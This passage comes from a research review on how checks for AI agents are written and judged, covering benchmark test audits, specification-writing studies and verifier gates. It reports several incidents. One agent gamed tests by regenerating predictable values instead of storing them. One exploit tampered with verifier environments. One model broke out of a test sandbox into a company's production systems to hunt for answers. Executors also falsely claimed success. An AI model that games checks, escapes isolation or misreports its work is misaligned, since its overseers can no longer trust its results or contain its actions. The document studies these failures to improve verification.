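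This is the opposite of the pattern in Veritas, perhaps partly because of the examples the models had. Each model could run its specification on three sample cases, but the specification should have accepted all three. Such cases can reveal that a condition is too strict, but not that it is too weak. In Veritas, there were no correct solutions to try. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it suggests giving whoever writes a check both cases it should accept and cases it should reject.

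One problem asks for all the whole numbers in a range to be split into pairs whose members have no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex required only that the two numbers in a pair not both be even:

```
a % 2 != 0 || b % 2 != 0      the model's condition
gcd(a, b) == 1                the problem's condition
```

Two even numbers always share the factor 2, so every right answer meets the model's condition, but some wrong answers meet it too. For the numbers 3 to 6, the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 6) meet the condition, although 3 and 6 are both divisible by 3. A right answer would be (3, 4) and (5, 6).

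Another problem asks for the four sticks that form the best rectangle by a given formula. The same model wrote a function to compare rectangles by that formula but never used it. Its post-condition accepted any rectangle the sticks could form.

GPT-5.3-Codex could usually solve the problems for which it wrote a wrong specification. When asked to write ordinary programs for 187 of these problems, it solved 153 (82%). An agent that can do a task may therefore still write a bad check for it, and so may a separate author that understands the task well.

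Agarwal and colleagues also ran GPT-5.3-Codex three times on the full set. It got 75.6% of the specifications right at least once, but only 34.8% right all three times. If the failures had been independent, all three attempts would have failed on about 8% of the problems, but they failed on 24%. A second specification from the same model would expose some errors, but the model tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems.

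The model was also unreliable at reviewing its own specifications. As judge, GPT-5.3-Codex approved 49 of the 191 specifications that compiled but failed the hidden tests, and rejected 26 of the 336 that passed. The researchers did not try a different model as judge, so they could not tell how many of the wrong approvals came from errors the model made both as writer and as judge.

Newer models still often fail at this kind of work. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had models write specifications in the proof-checking language Lean for 300 programming problems. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 57.7% of the problems on the first try, and GPT-5.6-Sol on 29.8%. These scores are not comparable with the earlier ones, because the language, problems and criteria differ.

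For each problem in the same study's dataset, Wang and colleagues pair a post-condition that states the requirement with one that a computer can run, and prove that the two agree on every valid input. An expert then compared the 300 test problems with their original descriptions and found 9 errors in which both versions contained the same misunderstanding. The proofs could not reveal these errors because they compare the two versions only with each other.

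### A condition writer that never sees the actions

*SciHorizon-ELAB* (Qin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applies the separation to individual steps. Its system turns written laboratory procedures into tasks for simulated robots. One agent converts the procedure into an ordered list of steps and sets up the scene. For each step, a planning agent then chooses robot actions from a library of 30 skills, and a condition-planning agent writes what must be true for the step to count as done.

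The condition writer sees the steps and the scene but not the robot's program. For a step that moves a flask to a heater, the program might make the robot approach the flask, grasp it, carry it and let go. A writer who could see those commands could just test whether the gripper had closed and opened. Without them, the writer has to base the condition on the intended result, such as the flask's position on the heater. Conditions can also cover timing, such as requiring that the robot not touch a vessel until someone has lit the lamp.

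Both agents still start from the same list of steps. If the first agent confuses two containers, the program can move the wrong one and still meet the condition. To catch such mistakes, another model compares images of the run with the original procedure. The system accepts a task only if the program compiles and runs, every condition holds in the right order, and the image review finds no problem.

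Qin and colleagues tested the system on 100 task commands that used only objects and operations already in its libraries. It produced an acceptable task on the first attempt for 58 of them. Rerunning the simulation produced acceptable tasks for another 15, and automatically correcting the scene did so for 8 more. A person had to fix the remaining 19, which took one or two minutes each.

This trial measures the whole system, so a failure could come from the robot's actions, the condition, the scene or the simulator. The researchers did not run a version in which the condition writer could see the program, so they could not show whether its conditions would have been weaker. The trial also gives little information about the wrong runs that the conditions would accept.

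Hiding the program has a practical use apart from catching errors. The researchers used the conditions to evaluate three robot-control models that choose their own movements, the best of which completed 49.7% of its attempts on ten tasks. A condition about where the flask ends up can be used to evaluate any of these models, while a model might fail a condition tied to one program's movements even if it reached the same result in another way.

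## Evidence on checks written by people

A user knows what a task is for, so having people write the checks might make them stronger. Coding benchmarks provide the best evidence on this, because working software developers wrote the tests and several teams have since audited them.

### What audits of developers' tests found

Each task in SWE-bench comes from a bug report that the developers of an open-source project resolved. Their fix came with tests. Some of these fail before the fix and pass after it, while others pass both times and check that the rest of the program still works. An agent sees only the bug report and the old code, and its own fix must pass both kinds of test.

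OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified by having 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each task (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). The reviewers rated each task from 0 to 3 on two problems, a bug report that said too little and tests that would reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 from any one reviewer counted against the task. By this rule, 61.1% of the tasks had tests that might reject valid solutions, and 38.3% had an unclear bug report. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks for these or other reasons.

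The 61.1% figure is high partly because a task was counted if any one of three reviewers flagged it. If each reviewer had independently flagged 27% of the tasks, 61% would have received at least one flag (1 − 0.73³). Reviewers probably agreed more often than chance, so the typical reviewer likely flagged more than 27% of the tasks, though fewer than 61%. OpenAI thought the filter was probably overzealous.

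Some of the faults are beyond dispute, however. One bug report was about a function that ignored a setting called `copy`. The developers decided to retire the setting, and their test required a warning whose exact wording they had settled on while discussing the fix. An agent that made the setting work would fail, and so would one that retired it with a differently worded warning.

The screening was much less suited to finding weak tests. Neither rated question covered whether a wrong fix could pass, although reviewers could mention this in a free-text field. A year later, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for weak tests in *UTBoost*. They had GPT-4o write extra tests for each task, then ran these on the developers' fix and on coding agents' fixes that had passed the original tests. When an agent's fix behaved differently from the developers' fix, two of the researchers examined the case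 by hand.

The original tests were insufficient for 26 of the 500 tasks. Agents had submitted 584 fixes that passed those tests for the 26 tasks, and 92 of the fixes (about 16%) were wrong. In one task, a function that fits a curve to pairs of numbers had to handle missing values. The developers' test had missing values in both columns. One agent's fix removed the missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then had different lengths. It passed the developers' test but failed when only one column had a missing value.

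The count of 26 tasks is a minimum, because a weak test was found only if GPT-4o wrote a test that exposed it and some agent had submitted a wrong fix. The 16% is the share of accepted fixes that were wrong, counting only tasks already known to have weak tests, so it is not a false acceptance rate or an estimate for the whole benchmark.

Yu and colleagues found another 79 wrong fixes in SWE-bench Verified that had counted as passes because the program that read the test logs misread some of the tests' names. Even when a person writes a good test, the verdict can be wrong if the verifier loses the result.

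In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported a review of 138 of the benchmark's tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that the task never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that the task description left out. For example, one description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a fix for three.

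The engineers found these faults in about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500, although human reviewers had already approved every task. The sample was well suited to finding tests that are too strict, which make agents fail, but poorly suited to finding weak tests, which would more often be among the tasks that o3 always passed.

SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set with longer tasks, also takes its tests from the history of real software projects. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. After investigator agents examined these, a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

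| Audit | Tasks examined | Tests too strict | Tests too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of SWE-bench, 2024 | 1,699 chosen at random | 61.1% flagged by at least one of three reviewers | No separate rating |
| *UTBoost*, 2025 | All 500 in SWE-bench Verified | Not the aim | 5.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, February 2026 | 138 that o3 often failed | 54.3% | No figure given |
| SWE-Bench Pro, July 2026 | 286 flagged out of 731 | No overall figure given | 4.1% of the 731 by the agents' count, 9.4% by the engineers' |

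Models sometimes pass broken tasks on SWE-Bench Pro. The best models had reached 80.3%, although only 66% to 73% of the tasks were sound by the two counts. They must therefore have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 8% to 14% of the benchmark. Weak tests, lucky guesses or memorization of the original fix could explain some of those passes.

People make both kinds of error when they write checks, so being too strict isn't limited to the generated checks that *Veritas* measured. But unlike a user who states a requirement before the work begins, the developers wrote these tests to go with a particular fix, which they had usually written or at least seen. OpenAI gives this as a reason the tests were too strict. In that respect, the tests resemble a planner's post-conditions more than checks written from the task alone, and the audits are better evidence about people who know the solution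 than about people in general.

### The database that did not store its data

*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, May 2026) describes a system in which AI agents build a complete key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a key and returns it on request. People write the requirements, the hardware limits and the expected workload. The agents then write a program, test it for correctness and speed, and revise it many times.

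After about twelve rounds without progress, one key-value store became about six times faster and still passed every correctness test. A human reviewer, surprised by the jump, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that handled reads. The benchmark generated its values with a fixed formula from the key and a small starting number. The agent had noticed this, so instead of saving the values, its store kept only 16 bytes per key and recalculated each value when a test read it.

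A sample specification in the paper shows why this is so fast. It has 250 million keys, 100-byte values and an 8 GB memory limit. The values would take up 25 GB, so most would have to go on disk. The numbers needed to recalculate them would take up 16 bytes per key, or 4 GB in total, and fit in memory.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley who worked on the project, has since used the story in a conference talk, which Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, recounts. It is also the main example in a paper that Stoica wrote with many of the same colleagues. There, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, describe development as a loop that ends when:

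```
E(P, R, M) = pass
```

*P* is the program, *R* is the written requirements, and *M* is the model, which here means the assumed conditions of use, not a language model. *E* is the evaluator, such as a set of tests. Even if the evaluator works perfectly, the requirements may not match what people want, and the assumptions may not match the real world.

| Gap | Where the mismatch lies | In the key-value store | When buying a kettle |
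|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement gap | Between what people want and what they wrote | Nobody wrote that the store must keep whatever values it receives | Nobody wrote that the kettle must be new |
| Model gap | Between the assumed conditions and the real ones | Test values followed a formula, but customers' values will not | The price limit assumes that listed prices include tax, but this shop adds tax later |
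| Evaluation gap | Between the written requirements and what the evaluator catches under the assumed conditions | The tests could miss an error that occurs only when two users write at once | The verifier reads only the first item in the cart |

A formal proof can close the evaluation gap, because it covers every case that the assumptions allow, but it can't close the other two gaps. For example, better tests of the cart would not show that the user wanted a new kettle.

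The key-value store's requirements may not have had a gap. The sample requirements that Liu and colleagues print already state that a read must return the last value written, and a store that relies on the benchmark's formula would break that rule for almost any other value. On this reading, the only problem was that the test values were predictable, and random values would have exposed the shortcut without a new requirement. Krentsel and colleagues would fix both the requirements and the test values, and an explicit storage requirement might still catch a different shortcut.

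Two other cases from the project fit the framework better. In one, the specification allowed 8 GB of memory, and the first working store used all of it while idle, then ran out within 30 seconds of the test. The person who wrote the specification had assumed any sensible design would leave some memory free. After the researchers added a field for free memory, the same agent left about 15% free. The problem was in the specification, and fixing it did not require a more capable agent.

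In the other case, the keys in the test data were whole numbers with almost no gaps between them. The agent wrote a store that treated each key as a position in a long list, which was very fast but would return wrong data for most other kinds of key. Liu and colleagues regard this as cheating if the real keys will vary. If the real keys will also be consecutive numbers, the design is good, and the specification should include that fact. The program and the tests are the same either way, so only someone who knows how people will use the store can decide whether it should pass.

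The false acceptance was discovered because a sixfold gain looked suspicious. A 10% gain from the same trick might not have led anyone to read the code. The researchers now have an auditing agent regularly look for such shortcuts and add tests against the ones it finds, so the check grows during the work and a model writes part of it.

Adding reviewers helps less than one might expect. Krentsel and colleagues argue that reviewers who work from the same requirements and assumptions will often miss the same omission, even if they use different models. Unlike the programmers in the N-version experiments, these reviewers may apply the written requirements correctly and still fail because the requirements are incomplete. A reviewer with practical experience can still notice that a database should store data, as the human reviewer did.

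Sometimes a person can write a complete check. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers and must return their sum modulo 256. There are only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and the requirement determines the right answer for each. Even then, the check covers only the arithmetic, not the circuit's speed or power use.

### Criteria that change when people see the work

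Krentsel and colleagues describe three obstacles to writing a complete list of requirements for most tasks. First, people can often recognize a bad result without being able to state the rule it breaks. Second, they discover what they want as they go. For example, a manager may not realize that large refunds need human approval until an agent issues one for over a thousand dollars. Third, nobody can consider every situation a system might face and judge the right behavior in each.

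A model trained on a person's past decisions would not remove these obstacles. It could match every recorded decision and still differ from the person on new cases, and no one could tell from the records which cases those will be.

Shankar (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, reported the same difficulty from work on EvalGen, a tool that helps people check the output of language models. EvalGen suggests criteria, then writes several possible checks for them, either as short Python programs or as instructions for a model that acts as judge. The user meanwhile grades some of the outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen selects the checks that agree best with those grades.

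Users needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out what their criteria were. Shankar calls this "criteria drift". Some criteria even seemed to depend on the particular outputs a user had seen, so the user could not have stated them beforehand. The design, however, assumes that users know their criteria and can apply them. The models of 2024 are long out of date, but the finding is about people, and better models don't obviously change it.

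Suppose the shopper's first attempt puts a refurbished blue kettle in the cart for $31. It meets every stated condition: one kettle, blue, at most $40. The user sees it and realizes that they want a new one. The question of new or refurbished had not come up until that kettle appeared, so the user didn't misread their own request or write a careless check.

This makes it harder to follow the advice to write the check before the attempt and then leave it alone. That rule stops the check's author from adapting it to the agent's work, but it also stops the user from correcting an omission. When a user changes a criterion after seeing the result, it can be hard to tell whether they have learned what they want or are making excuses for what they got. A reasonable compromise is to let the user revise the criteria after looking at some sample attempts, and then judge new attempts by the revised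 version. This works for a task the agent will repeat, but for a single purchase the user may have to look at the cart before paying.

A few graded examples are also weak evidence that a check is strict enough. A check that wrongly accepts 20% of bad outputs will still reject all five bad outputs in a graded set about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 33%), and so look perfect. With twenty bad outputs, the chance falls to about 1%. This limit matters for EvalGen, which asks users to grade only some of the outputs because grading is tedious.

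### A model drafts the rules and the user decides

If people judge rules better than they write them, a model could draft the check and leave the decision to the user. In *VeriPlan*, Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025) built an everyday planning system on this principle, using GPT-4 as the language model.

The user describes the task and its constraints in ordinary language, and GPT-4 proposes a plan. A "rule translator" turns the constraints into logical formulas, then translates these back into English so that the user can confirm or correct them. The user also sets how strict each rule should be. A model checker, a conventional program that searches all the states a system can reach, then tests the plan against the rules. If the plan violates any, the user and GPT-4 both receive the violations, and GPT-4 tries again.

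In the paper's example, a counselor must take three relatives from a waiting room to a therapy room, one at a time. Call them Ann, Ben and Cat. Ann and Ben must never be alone together, and neither must Ben and Cat. The first rule might look like this:

```
always not (Ann and Ben are together, and the counselor is elsewhere)
```

The counselor can take Ben first, go back for Ann, bring Ben back, take Cat across and then fetch Ben. A plan that starts with Ann leaves Ben and Cat alone in the waiting room. Both plans end with everyone in the therapy room, so a check on the final state would accept either.

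In this arrangement, a model writes the check, but the user must approve the rules. The user can therefore catch a misreading of the request before any work begins. For example, if the planner thought that "the kettle we had before" meant the last one the user looked at, a confirmation that named the specific kettle would let the user correct the mistake.

Lee and colleagues tested VeriPlan with 12 people, removing some features to see what each contributed. Participants were more satisfied with the full version and rated its plans and usability higher. Control over how strict the rules were also made planning more flexible. But the study is small, and these results concern what people thought of the plans. They don't show how often participants approved a wrong rule, which matters most for a weak check.

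A user could approve a wrong rule because its English translation looks right even though the underlying formula is wrong. They could also overlook a missing rule, since reading a list of correct rules doesn't reveal what is missing. A formal language that reads almost like English would help with the first problem, because the user could confirm the rule itself instead of a translation, but it wouldn't help them notice missing rules.

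Lorica gives a mathematical example of the first problem. Researchers compared a written proof about the equations of fluid motion with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. In one place, the Lean version needed a stronger assumption and so proved a weaker result. The computer had checked the Lean version correctly, but that version did not prove the same statement as the written one. Lorica recommends that a model that turns instructions into rules also list the assumptions it added, the requirements it changed and the ambiguities it could not resolve. The user could then focus on a few decisions instead of the full list of rules, though this depends on the model identifying its own assumptions.

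### Assertions left weak on purpose

A weak assertion can be a sensible choice if another check covers what it leaves out. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) combines checks in this way in a benchmark of everyday office and household tasks across 35 simulated services, including email, calendars and online payments. About 300 human annotators wrote the tasks and the material for judging them.

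Each task has up to four checks, and an attempt must pass all that apply. Assertions in ordinary code test the final state of the services. One language-model judge compares the agent's changes with those of a reference solution, and others read the final message to the user and check whether the agent followed instructions about how to work. The annotators deliberately wrote weak assertions where many outcomes would be equally good. For an email, which could be worded in many ways, the assertion confirms only that the agent sent it, and a judge reads the content.

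In one task, a bakery's assistant must record a customer's extra order of six bread rolls and 24 croissants. The assertion for the number of rolls treats entries in the spreadsheet as follows:

| Entry for the rolls | Right? | Assertion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Yes | Pass |
| 6.0 | Yes | Pass |
| half a dozen | Yes | Pass |
| two dozen | No | Pass |
| 1 | No | Fail |
| (blank) | No | Fail |

The code compares numbers but accepts any other text, because it can't interpret it. If the correct answer were six, the code alone would accept "two dozen", while a stricter version that required a numeral would reject "half a dozen". The annotators therefore left the text to the language-model judge to interpret. In an audit of 200 recorded attempts, the judge's decisions matched those of human reviewers in 97.5% of cases.

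The annotators still made some assertions too strict. After running their experiments, Yang and colleagues used cases where the assertions and the judge disagreed to find and loosen those assertions. They estimate that before this correction the assertions had wrongly rejected 2.1% of all attempts. Since 49.2% of attempts succeeded, that would be roughly 4% of the correct ones, assuming they would have passed the other checks. A language model reviewed the sampled disagreements, so the estimate depends partly on its judgment. The estimate also excludes errors that the assertions and the judge both made.

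These checks have a far better record than the SWE-bench tests, although the measurements aren't directly comparable. The annotators wrote them to judge other people's solutions, and had instructions to tolerate differences that don't matter. The checks then went through three rounds of review at one company and another at a second company, where about 60 people worked on quality control. So careful human work can produce good checks, but no user will do this much work for an everyday purchase such as a kettle.

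Yang and colleagues also ran into the problem of unstated knowledge. Reference solutions that annotators wrote by hand often relied on judgment and background knowledge that an agent could not reproduce. The researchers instead had the annotator guide a model through the task, correcting it where it went wrong, and used the successful run as the reference.

The bakery task also shows why some checks need information from the user, whoever writes them. The user's request left out the quantities, which only the user knew. One agent asked for them and got them right. The same model in a different software setup recorded one roll and one croissant without asking. If that agent had written its own post-condition, it would probably have required the spreadsheet to show one of each, and the wrong order would have passed.

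Such guesses are common. In the tasks designed to require a question to the user, the agent never consulted the user in 29.5% of attempts. Only 4.7% of those attempts succeeded, compared with 50.5% of attempts in which the user replied. By writing even a crude check on the quantities, a user supplies the missing numbers.

### Keeping the check out of the agent's reach

A user's check constrains an agent only if the agent can't change it. If a user writes a rule about the cart's contents in a settings file that the agent can edit, the agent still decides whether the rule applies.

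*Veritas* cites an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. The official verifiers ran their tests in an environment that the agent or its code could modify, then trusted the output. People had written the tests carefully, but that did not prevent the exploit. The exploit was a deliberate test of the benchmarks, so it shows that the verdicts were open to tampering, not how often agents tamper with them unprompted.

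Agents sometimes exploit tests without being told to. When Liu and colleagues gave their specifications to Claude Code without the auditor and other parts of their system, it either exploited the tests or produced stores that performed 1.3 to 5.4 times worse. Running the verifier where the agent has no write access prevents it from altering the tests, but not from exploiting what they omit, as the store that recalculated its values did without changing the tests.

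An agent may also go looking for the answers to a test. Krentsel and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model, searching for the benchmark's reference solutions, broke out of a cybersecurity test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluators had assumed the environment was isolated. For this reason, Lorica prefers removing an agent's access to a system over telling the agent to avoid it.

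Hiding a check works only if the model hasn't already seen its contents in training. SWE-bench hides its tests, but they come from public projects. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. While working, the model recalled from the software's release notes that a later version had introduced a setting with that name, which made it easy to pass a test that was unfairly strict for other agents. A user's check on a new request avoids this problem because neither the request nor the check was in any training data.

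## How agent systems assign the writing and judging of checks

An agent's developer has to decide who writes its checks, what the writer has seen before writing them, who judges the outcome, and what evidence the judge uses. Predicate leaves open who writes the checks, and its developers have run their shopping task with steps from a person and with steps from a planner. In March 2026, Anthropic described a coding system in which two agents agree on what "done" means before one of them writes the code. Playwright, Microsoft's tool for testing websites, comes with agents that write tests and repair failing ones.

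Four papers cover agents that operate ordinary software for a user. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) adds a gate that inspects the finished work before a run can end. In *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes down the required outcomes at the start. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, where the user can edit what must change and what must stay the same. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that had no working check on its finished tasks.

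| System | Who writes the check | What the author has seen | Who judges | Evidence | What the developers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate | A person or the planner | The task and, for the planner, its own plan | A program | A snapshot of the page | Single runs |
| Anthropic's coding system | The coding agent, with the evaluator's consent | The product specification, but not the new code | The evaluator, another agent | The running application | A few showcase runs |
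| Playwright's test agents | An agent | A test plan and the live site | A program | The live site | Nothing, design only |
| Agent in *CURA* | Nobody | Not applicable | The executor | Its own report | Reports against real outcomes |
| StateAct | The gate | The task and the finished work | The gate | Files and application data | Success with and without the gate, wrong verdicts |
| StructAgent | A model, though the verifier can change the tests | The task and the first screen | The verifier | Screenshots, files and application data | The whole system, wrong verdicts |
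| TaskVM | A model, then the user | The goal and the current screen | A separate verifier | New screenshots | The whole system, a user study |

Only the StateAct study compares runs with and without the check, so only it can show what the check itself contributed to success.

### Nine steps from a person, seven or eight from a planner

When a person wrote the steps for Predicate's shopping task, all nine passed. When the planner wrote them, seven of eight passed in one run and all seven in another. These are single runs by a vendor, too few to show whether the person or the planner writes better steps. If each step independently had a 72% chance of passing, all nine would still pass about one time in twenty, and 72% is well below the planner's combined pass rate of 93% (14 of 15).

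A fair comparison would apply both sets of checks to the same attempts. A step passes when it meets its own condition, so whoever writes easier conditions will get more passes from the same executor, and more runs alone would not correct for that.

The planner also wrote a brittle selector for the checkout. A selector tells a program which element of a page to look for, and a brittle one depends on details that can vary, such as the exact wording of a label. In a check, it can cause a false rejection when the agent reaches the checkout but the page doesn't match the selector. Accepting any button, as tonyww's posted condition does, would avoid this error but could pass the wrong page.

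### Agreeing on "done" before the code exists

Anthropic's system builds a complete application from a prompt of one to four sentences. A planner expands the prompt into a product specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator tests the result. The developer told the planner to avoid detailed technical decisions, because a mistake in one would carry over into everything built on it. But this left the specification too general to test against, so the first version of the system added a "sprint contract".

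Before each sprint, a stretch of work on one feature, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree on a contract. Once the generator has written the code, the evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would, tests the criteria in the contract and reports bugs. It also scores the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score falls below its threshold, the sprint fails and the generator gets detailed feedback.

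The agent that does the work drafts its own standard, but another agent has to accept it before any new code is written, so the standard can't be tailored to that code. Both agents still rely on the planner's reading of the prompt. The developer had asked the planner to be ambitious, and it turned a one-sentence prompt for a program that makes video games into 16 features over ten sprints. The contract for the third sprint, on the level editor, had 27 criteria. A user who wanted something small could get an application that passes dozens of tests for features they never requested.

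Anthropic had one agent do the work and another judge it because agents tended to respond to their own work by "confidently praising" it, even when a person could see it was mediocre. Adding a separate evaluator did not solve this immediately. Early evaluators tested superficially, and they found real problems but then dismissed them and approved the work. The developer read their logs, looked for judgments a person would disagree with, and rewrote the evaluator's instructions over several rounds. Tuning the evaluator this way was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work. Although no person wrote the contracts, the developer still set standards for the work through the evaluator's instructions.

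The evidence that this works comes from a few examples. An agent working alone on the game maker produced a game that did not respond to input. The full system produced a playable game with some rough physics, but cost more than 20 times as much. The full system also had a planner and a much larger budget, so the comparison can't show how much the contract or the evaluator contributed.

Criteria can also improve an agent's work before anyone uses them to judge it, as Xu and colleagues suspected of VeriMAP's checks. In related work on web design, the developer wrote four criteria and gave them to both the generator and the evaluator. The generator's first designs, made before it received any feedback, were better than designs made without such instructions. The phrase "museum quality" in the criteria also had the side effect of making the designs look more alike.

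Anthropic removed parts of the system as its models improved. With Claude Opus 4.5, it no longer had to clear the agent's context between sessions. With Opus 4.6, it dropped the sprints and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. Anthropic doesn't state whether the agents still agreed on a contract, but the evaluator's later feedback refers to the planner's specification. The evaluator remained useful for tasks near the limit of the generator's ability. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the recording button didn't record. Anthropic considered the evaluator an unnecessary expense on easier tasks.

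In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user can set the condition for finishing with the `/goal` command, and a model other than the one doing the work judges whether the agent has met it. No planner has to guess what the user would accept, but the user may write a weak condition. For example, the agent could meet the condition "all the tests pass" by deleting the failing tests. "All the tests pass and no test file has changed" would rule that out, but the user would have to foresee the problem to write it.

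### An agent that repairs failing tests

Playwright's documentation describes three test agents. A planner explores a website and writes a test plan in ordinary language. A generator turns the plan into test programs, trying out selectors and assertions on the live site as it writes them. When a test fails, a healer replays the steps, inspects the page, edits the test and runs it again. It repeats this until the test passes or it reaches a limit, and it can skip a test if it concludes that the site itself is broken.

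This is a sensible way to deal with brittle selectors. If a shop renames its "Checkout" button "Pay now", the old test fails even though customers can still buy things, and a new selector fixes the test. But letting the healer edit tests could also hide a real fault. Suppose a bug makes the shop charge for two kettles when the customer ordered one. If the healer changed the expected total to match the page, the test would pass despite the bug.

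The healer must therefore decide whether the test or the site is wrong, often from little more than the site's current behavior. The generator has the same problem when it tests its assertions on the live site. The documentation includes no measurements of how often the agents get this wrong. A team could reduce the risk by letting the healer change selectors and waiting times freely but having a person approve any change to an expected result.

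### A "verifying" phase that checked nothing

Kumar and colleagues' agent used one model in three roles: judging whether a task was feasible, planning it and executing it. When the executor reported that it was done, the software entered a "verifying" phase, which recorded the report and declared success without checking anything. Kumar and colleagues stress that the pipeline shipped this way and that they did not set it up for the experiment.

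The system fully solved 290 of 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, and failed 71. Of the failures, 64 ended with the executor claiming success, six ran out of steps, and a content filter stopped one. The executor had a tool for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls. The researchers found no sign of deliberate deception.

The executor's claims of success were right 81% of the time (267 of 331). Since the agent solved 80% of all the tasks, a user learned almost nothing from a claim of success. The claims were least reliable on long runs. They were right 88% of the time when made within ten steps, but only 41% of the time when made after more than fifty.

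### A gate that receives only the task and the machine

StateAct's main agent works mostly through code, reading and changing the files and data behind desktop applications. When the agent declares that it has finished, the software starts a gate with a fresh context. The gate receives the user's exact request and access to the machine. It can run commands and read files, but it can't use the file editor, and it doesn't receive the agent's messages, plan, reasons for finishing or expected answers. The gate must find the file or record that the user asked for, and must not rely on a side file that the agent created. If the gate rejects the work, the agent tries to fix the problem, for up to three rounds.

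The gate chooses what to check and also judges the result, while Rosset and colleagues separate these jobs. The agent's account can't sway the gate, but the gate can already see the finished work when it chooses its criteria.

In one example, the gate rejected the agent's calendar import because only 8 of the 14 events in the downloaded file had reached the calendar. In another, the gate worked out the status of 40 sales leads from the original sources and found one status that the agent had taken from an outdated record. The agent corrected it and passed.

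Yang and colleagues tested StateAct with Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 longer tasks. It fully solved 29 tasks (26.9%) with the gate and 25 (23.1%) without it. The average score, which includes partial credit, was 61.6% with the gate and 57.5% without. The four extra tasks could be ordinary variation between runs, but a small benefit is plausible because the gate sent the agent back on 28 tasks, and the agent ended up fully solving 6 of them.

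The gate's final verdicts were much less impressive. Three runs never reached it, and the other 105 ended like this:

| Final verdict | Fully right | Not fully right |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 28 | 68 |
| Fail | 1 | 8 |

The gate therefore accepted 68 of 76 imperfect results, a false acceptance rate of 89%, and rejected only one right result. Of the runs it passed, 29% were fully right, compared with 28% of all the runs that reached it. These figures count only the gate's final decisions, not the errors that the agent fixed after an earlier rejection, so they understate how useful the gate was. The imperfect results also varied widely in quality. The 79 imperfect tasks, including the three that never reached the gate, earned about 48% of the available credit on average.

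Yang and colleagues attribute most of the wrong passes to incorrect values or reasoning, and judge that a better check of the files' structure could have caught only 14. When the gate worked out an answer from the same source and interpreted it as the agent had, it reached the same wrong result. Hiding the agent's account did not help with these errors, which models tend to share even when they work separately. In some cases, the user could have helped by stating how to interpret the source.

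### Required outcomes set at the start

StructAgent has a model, called the initializer, write the criteria before any work begins. The initializer reads the request and the first screen, then lists a short chain of required outcomes. It includes an outcome only if losing it would force the agent to redo other work, so an open menu doesn't count. It can attach a test to each outcome, such as text that a file must contain or a formula that a spreadsheet cell must hold. Because the initializer hasn't seen a plan, it writes these checks essentially from the task alone.

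Each outcome starts as pending. The planner and the executor can claim to have achieved it, but only the verifier can mark it as verified or withdraw that status if later evidence contradicts it. When the planner declares the whole task finished, an auditor makes a final check. In one task, the agent had to enter 21 conference cities in a spreadsheet and claimed to be finished after 8. The auditor rejected the claim, and the agent filled in the rest.

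The tests are less fixed than the outcomes, because after the agent has acted, the verifier can judge an outcome from the screen or choose a different test. Its instructions also tell it to follow the user's request if an outcome's description is wrong. The verifier can therefore correct the initializer's mistakes, but some of the tests come from a model that has already seen the attempt. By default, the verifier uses the same model as the rest of the system.

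With Qwen3.5-27B, StructAgent solved 62.2% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, while the model alone solved 31.6%. The gain comes from the whole system, which also adds planning, memory and special tools for office documents. Agent S3, an earlier framework with a different design, reached 60.2% with the same model. Wu and colleagues did not report results for StructAgent without the gate, so the gate's effect on success is unknown.

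StructAgent measured its verifier's errors at the end of 354 runs and compared them with those of a verifier that used only screenshots. StructAgent's verifier accepted 81% of the correct runs, and the screenshot verifier accepted 67%. The reported scores imply that about 72% and 73% of the accepted runs, respectively, were correct, so StructAgent's verifier also accepted more of the incorrect runs. If 62% of the 354 runs were correct, as in the main results, the false acceptance rates were roughly 50% and 40%. Access to files and application data mainly prevented false rejections, but apparently also led to some false acceptances.

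The researchers also reviewed 100 disagreements between the two verifiers partway through tasks. StructAgent's verifier was right in 63, the screenshot verifier was right in 31, and 6 were unclear. The screenshot verifier tended to be right when StructAgent's had relied on outdated data or on something that only resembled the required outcome. In a separate review of 83 runs that scored zero, Wu and colleagues blamed the verifier for 30% of the failures, about as often as they blamed the planner or the executor.

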